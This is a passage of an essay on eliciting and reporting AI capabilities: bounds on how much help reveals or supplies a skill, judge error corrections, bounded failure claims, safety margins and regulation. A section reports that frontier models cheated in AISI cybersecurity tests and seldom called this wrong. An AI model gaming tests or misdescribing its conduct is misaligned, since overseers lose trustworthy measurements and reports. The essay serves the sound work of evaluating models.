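Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each with four equally likely options. Someone who only guesses gets 25% right. To raise that person's accuracy to *a*, a helper has to provide at least

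log₂ 4 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/3)

bits per question. For an accuracy of 80%, this is 0.96 bits, or about 960 bits for the whole test. Now suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 general prompts, such as "Work carefully", and reports the best one. Choosing one prompt out of 1,000 can convey at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. If that prompt raises a model's score from 25% to 80%, nearly all the information about the answers came from the model.

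*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. When the researchers instead forced the base model to begin every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain. The word carries no information about any particular problem, so the base model must already have had that part of the skill.

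In the other experiment, the base model wrote most of each answer, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the two disagreed. This recovered 90.5% of the gain, with the trained model choosing only about 4% of the tokens. But the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model, which had access to the problem, chose roughly 250 tokens per answer. Those tokens could easily carry the ten bits needed to specify a number from 0 to 999. The experiment shows that the trained model's advantage is concentrated in a small share of the tokens, but it doesn't show that the base model had the skill.

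The calculation can't rule out that the help taught a short method. The rules of long addition, for example, fit in a paragraph but give the right answer to any addition problem, and a few rules in GPT-5.5's scaffolds were enough to answer every BigToM question. As with scaffolds, a useful check is to try the same help on a much weaker model. If that model improves as much, the help probably supplied most of the skill.

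Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, extend the idea to fine-tuning. They measure how much useful information a model absorbs from *n* training examples as

EDL = (*l*₁ + *l*₂ + ... + *l*ₙ) − *nL*.

Here *l*ᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the *i*th answer using the model's predictions just before it trains on that answer, and *L* is the average number of bits per new answer after training. If the training answers are random, the model learns nothing that helps with new ones, and EDL is about zero.

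In an invented example, two models train on 1,000 answers, and both models' loss falls from 2 bits per answer to 0.2. The first makes all of its improvement after one example, so its EDL is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000, so its EDL is about 900 bits. Training probably only showed the first model which of its existing skills to use, while it taught the second a new one.

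Experiments suggest that revealing a skill does differ from supplying one. According to *Bits That Count*, bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes takes only a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the benefit of full fine-tuning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that models learned individual facts fastest when they already had partial knowledge of them.

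A low EDL still needs interpretation, because the value depends on the training method and a model can learn an answer format from very few examples. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, so that learning to write "The answer is" doesn't count as progress.

Whether a probe reveals a skill or supplies one depends on how much information its training labels contain about the test answers. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 2,000 true and false statements about which company made which bus, then tests it on who married whom. The labels contain up to 2,000 bits of information, but almost none of it is about marriages. If the probe ranks the right spouse first, the information about the couple must have come from the language model's hidden states.

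The probe could still have learned a general shortcut, such as that famous names are more often correct. The researcher should choose wrong answers that are as famous as the right ones, and check that a probe on a model that knows little about the couples does worse. If the probe fails on marriages, the model may still know the answers, because it may represent the two kinds of fact differently.

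### Leaked answers, lenient judges and cheating

A model may also succeed because it has seen the answers. If it can really solve 40% of a test and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the questions, it will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 55%. Extra help can make this worse, as when Liu and Han's agents used web access to download published fixes. To limit this problem, Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from their training data, and Yang added 276 recent contest problems, some newer than every model in the study.

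Automatic judges can credit a model with skills it lacks, as when ACD's judge accepted GPT-4o's description of a solid that couldn't exist. Suppose a judge passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 5% of the time will appear right 14.5% of the time, and about two thirds of the answers that pass will be wrong. Repeated attempts make this worse, because each one gives the judge another chance to pass a wrong answer.

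Evaluators can correct for this if people mark a sample of the answers. If the judge passes a share *r* of correct answers and a share *q* of wrong ones, then

true success rate = (observed rate − *q*) / (*r* − *q*).

In the example, this gives (14.5% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) = 5%. The correction is unreliable when real successes are rare, because a small error in *q* can then be larger than the result. Grading also matters, since the reach of Yang's 32-billion-parameter model was 1.3 points with one automatic method of checking answers and 0.4 with another.

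Models may also break the rules of a test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had cheated in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are lower bounds, because the automatic monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models wasn't a reliable check either, since they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

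These figures don't show how much cheating inflated the scores, because an attempt to cheat may fail. It is also unclear how to score runs where cheating succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, and cheats in 10 of those. Its success rate without cheating could be from 40% to 50%, because it might have solved some of the 10 legitimately. Counting all 10 as failures could turn a false positive into a false negative. It is better to close the loophole and rerun those tasks.

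### Checks for a claimed discovery

Before accepting that extra help revealed a hidden skill, an evaluator should check that:

1. The model couldn't have memorised the test answers or looked them up.
2. The help contains too little information about those answers to have supplied them.
3. A much weaker model doesn't improve as much with the same help.
4. The skill carries over to problems unlike those in the examples, the fine-tuning data or the probe's training set.
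5. The success recurs on fresh problems, with the arrangement and the number of attempts fixed in advance.
6. People have read a sample of the successful runs, looking for invalid reasoning, grading mistakes and cheating.

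## What may an evaluator conclude and report when a model fails?

A failed test shows that one model didn't reach some standard under the arrangements that somebody tried. If *T* is the set of those arrangements, the evaluator knows that

the maximum of *s(a)* over all *a* in *T* < *t*.

To conclude that the model lacks the capability, the evaluator also needs a reason to think that the model wouldn't have done much better under the untried arrangements. Without that reason, the evaluator can still report the failure, but must limit the claim to what the test covered and state what that was.

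### Writing a bounded claim

An evaluator should first check that the model really attempted the task. AISI reviewed 6,390 test transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found problems including refusals and faulty tools. A company may also be running a misconfigured or compressed copy of the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of ten governments' AI testing bodies, suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores to detect this.

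In a bounded claim, the evaluator states the model's exact version, the date, the prompt format, the tools, the token budget, and the number of attempts and agents. The evaluator also reports how hard they searched for a better result, since failure on one prompt written in ten minutes is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability than failure on fifty prompts tested over a month.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, describe an invented but typical paper whose abstract announces that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". The study behind it tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with no worked examples, no reasoning option, no tools and no web search. With made-up results, a better version would be:

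> In March 2026, GPT-4o mini correctly diagnosed 41 of 100 written cases, compared with 68 for family doctors. One copy of the model answered each case once, in at most 1,000 tokens, without worked examples, tools or web search. We tried three wordings on separate cases and used the best. We did not test newer models, longer reasoning or groups of agents.

An evaluator with room for only one sentence in an abstract could write that GPT-4o mini, answering once without tools, diagnosed fewer written cases correctly than family doctors did. This is barely longer than the original and harder for a journalist to turn into "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

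### How far published tests lag behind

*Frontier Lag*, first published in May 2026 and revised in September, measures how often papers invite this mistake. Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records and used a language model to pick out 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

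The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that could be placed on the scale. Successive generations of a model, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, differ by about 12 points on average, so the typical paper tested a model almost a generation behind. The gap was also growing by about four points a year.

The 10-point gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers don't say. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that tests with no date happened 180 days before publication. If a paper's tests were a year older than that, its model is being compared with rivals that didn't exist yet. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the scale, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than the rest, but their smaller gap is a reason not to blame researchers for the whole 10 points. The gap is larger for a reader who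 wants to know what AI can do now, because the frontier also moves between the test and the day they read the paper.

The index compares models but doesn't account for how people tested them. A paper that gave the best available model a poor prompt and no tools would have a gap of zero, even though losses from the set-up can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine separate choices each preserve 90% of a model's performance, only 39% remains, although they note that real choices aren't independent. A single index can also underrate a model that is very good in one narrow field.

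The audit found that only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on, and that about half of all abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of about the models tested.

None of this shows that the papers' conclusions are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge this, and they didn't rerun any of the tests with better models. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have used models further behind the frontier, but the data didn't confirm this. Still, using an old model is a bigger problem when a paper reports a failure than when it reports a success. A stronger model can probably do whatever a weaker one can, but a weaker model's failure is little evidence that a stronger one would fail too.

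VERSIO-AI, a proposed 13-item checklist for improving reporting, covers details such as the model version, test date, reasoning mode and tools. The checklist makes it easier to see what a paper tested, but readers can't learn from it whether some other set-up would have worked.

### Recording the search

AISI tries to address that problem by making the search more systematic. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, summarises a checklist for its own teams. They choose a baseline, decide what kind of analysis to do and run a small pilot. They then look for obvious failures they can fix, make sure the model has suitable tools, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. Researchers report both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts and readers can see what a negative result is based on.

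Under the protocol, evaluators also specify whose abilities the test should represent. People who might misuse a model differ in prompting skill, subject knowledge and computing budget. A failure with a simple prompt may be good evidence of what a novice could do with the model but very weak evidence of what a well-funded team could do.

The network's guidance builds on this protocol and suggests dividing the test items into three sets: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the other 20–30% for the final score. Without a separate set for the final score, evaluators may pick a prompt that happens to suit the test items and mistake the resulting score for the model's general ability.

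This division makes a failure on a small benchmark harder to interpret. With 100 items, perhaps 25 remain for the final test. If the model fails all 25, its true success rate could still be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level. According to the guidance, the percentages for dividing the items are only a rule of thumb, and the number of items matters more.

### When is a budget large enough?

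AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the token budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. A failure at that point is better evidence of a real limit than a failure while performance is still improving with budget. On the medical conversations in HealthBench, for example, every model levelled off within the usual budget.

However, a score can also stay flat because the model hasn't had enough tokens to succeed even once. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete one of AISI's tests, an attack on a simulated network called "The Last Ones". No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who compared 5 million with 20 million would have seen no completions at either budget and might have stopped raising it. Counting partial progress would help, if the task has stages that a tester can score.

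AISI hasn't published a general figure for these budgets. For now, it runs the hardest tasks at very large budgets and is working on ways to predict the results from runs with smaller budgets.

### What do the rules require?

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies with the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other means. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of models the duties cover. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

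The provisions on elicitation appear in several parts of the *Safety & Security Chapter*:

| Subject | What companies that sign the Code agree to do |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | Use state-of-the-art methods, at least match what relevant misusers could do, and match the tools and scaffolds expected in normal use |
| Resources | Give testers enough time, computation and engineering help, including help to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores |
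| Open-ended testing | Look for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of the model's capabilities |
| Safety margin | Allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test |
| Reporting | Tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model, what margins they used and when their reasons for proceeding would no longer hold |

For the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, companies must also define at least one level of risk that their model has not reached. Every company that follows the Code therefore has to make a negative claim about its model and support it with details of its tests, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public may see much less, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

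The Code requires a safety margin "appropriate" to the risk but gives no number. This is understandable, since ten points mean different things on different tests, but it lets the company choose the margin that determines whether its own model passes. The Code does direct companies to consider how accurate similar past assessments were, which could provide a basis for a number.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is less specific about testing. Its main sections set no elicitation method or fixed margin, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The policy instead requires a public Risk Report every three to six months, with the evidence on each model's capabilities and the company's reasoning about the danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version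 of the policy set capability levels with required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

A written argument can express uncertainty better than a pass-or-fail result. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. But such an argument is only as reliable as the tests it is based on, and a reader can't check it against a standard the company fixed in advance.

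Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research leaves a margin in another way, because the policy counts it as met if the company observes *or expects* AI research to double the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

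*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, compares eight companies' published testing with the Code's elicitation rules, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It checks for details such as flexible token limits in hacking tests. This is useful for comparing what companies disclose, but both models are now old, and a company may do more testing than it describes.

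### Can a failure ever count?

A developer might object that these demands have no end, because someone can always suggest another prompt, a larger budget or a better scaffold. If every failure by a model only means that the tester should have tried harder, no result could show that the model is safe to release, and the claim that it has a hidden skill can't be tested.

This is right about proof, but failures can still be evidence that a model lacks a skill. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has some skill. If it does, each test has an independent 60% chance of revealing the skill. If it doesn't, it always fails. The middle column below shows how quickly repeated failures should lower an evaluator's estimate of the probability that the model has the skill. The last column adds a 10% chance that, if the model has the skill, none of the tests can reveal it because they all share a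 blind spot.

| Failed tests | Chance of the skill, if every test could reveal it | Chance of the skill, with a possible shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 32% |
| 3 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 9% |

After five tests, more tests of the same kind barely change the figures in the last column. An evaluator with money left should spend it on a different kind of test or on different people. The 10% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for forms that haven't been thought of yet.

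Sometimes a tester can also estimate what a much larger search would find. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures the probability that each query produces some unwanted behaviour. The highest probability found rises predictably as the number of queries grows, and forecasts based on this trend worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the original test. But the forecasts only cover more queries of a similar kind, so they wouldn't reveal a skill that needs a new tool or a different format.

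### Matching the effort to the users

The usual reply to the objection is that testers don't have to try everything. They should try as hard as the people who could realistically use or misuse the model, and then leave a margin for later improvement. If *m* is the margin, the developer treats the model as below the threshold only if

*s(a)* + *m* < *t*.

In the invented bug-fixing test at the start, the model scored 47 with a small budget, and the threshold for extra safeguards was 50. With a margin of 10, the developer would have added the safeguards, correctly, because the model could really fix 63. A margin of three would have been enough, even though the score was 16 points too low.

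Real gaps can be much larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software problems differed by 29 points between a simple scaffold and the best public one, and the best score on one hacking benchmark rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work. A margin large enough to cover that 52-point rise would put nearly every model over a threshold of 50, so a margin works only after a serious attempt at elicitation.

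Evaluators have a reason to stop when another round of tests would cost more than the damage it can be expected to prevent. If a round costs $50,000 and wrongly clearing the model would do $10 million of damage, the round is worth paying for when it has more than a 0.5% chance of overturning the result, assuming that doing so would prevent the damage. Evaluators who kept records could estimate this chance from how often earlier extra rounds changed a conclusion. When the possible damage is a pandemic, this calculation would justify testing almost forever. The developer can instead stop trying to prove that the model lacks the skill and install the safeguards as if it had it.

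### Open weights and future methods

This reply works best for a model that stays on the developer's own computers. If users discover a better method, the developer can test again, restrict access or withdraw the model, as the Code requires when a risk becomes unacceptable. Nobody can recall published weights, so the margin would have to cover all later improvements in scaffolds and falls in prices. If the price of computation halved every six months, a run that costs $10,000 today would cost about $10 in five years, and an old failure that depended on a limited budget would then be weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

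Methods that nobody has invented yet are even harder to allow for, because past gains are a poor guide to the size of the next one. GPT-4o played bad chess until a blogger had it repeat the earlier moves, a trick that cost almost nothing. Even a tester who had matched the budget and skill of ordinary users could easily have missed it, and there was no obvious way to calculate beforehand how much margin to leave for it.

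When developers report that a model failed at a task, they can also state when that result should no longer be relied on, for example once token prices fall by a factor of ten or someone publishes a scaffold that does much better on similar tasks. The Code already requires companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing a model would fail. Such a condition can trigger a new test of a hosted model, but it can only serve as a warning about one whose weights are published.

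A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through its own service, which the Code lists as a possible safeguard. A few months of public use would expose the model to far more people and formats than the original tests did, while the developer could still decide not to publish the weights. This trial period wouldn't protect against a method that someone invents a year later.
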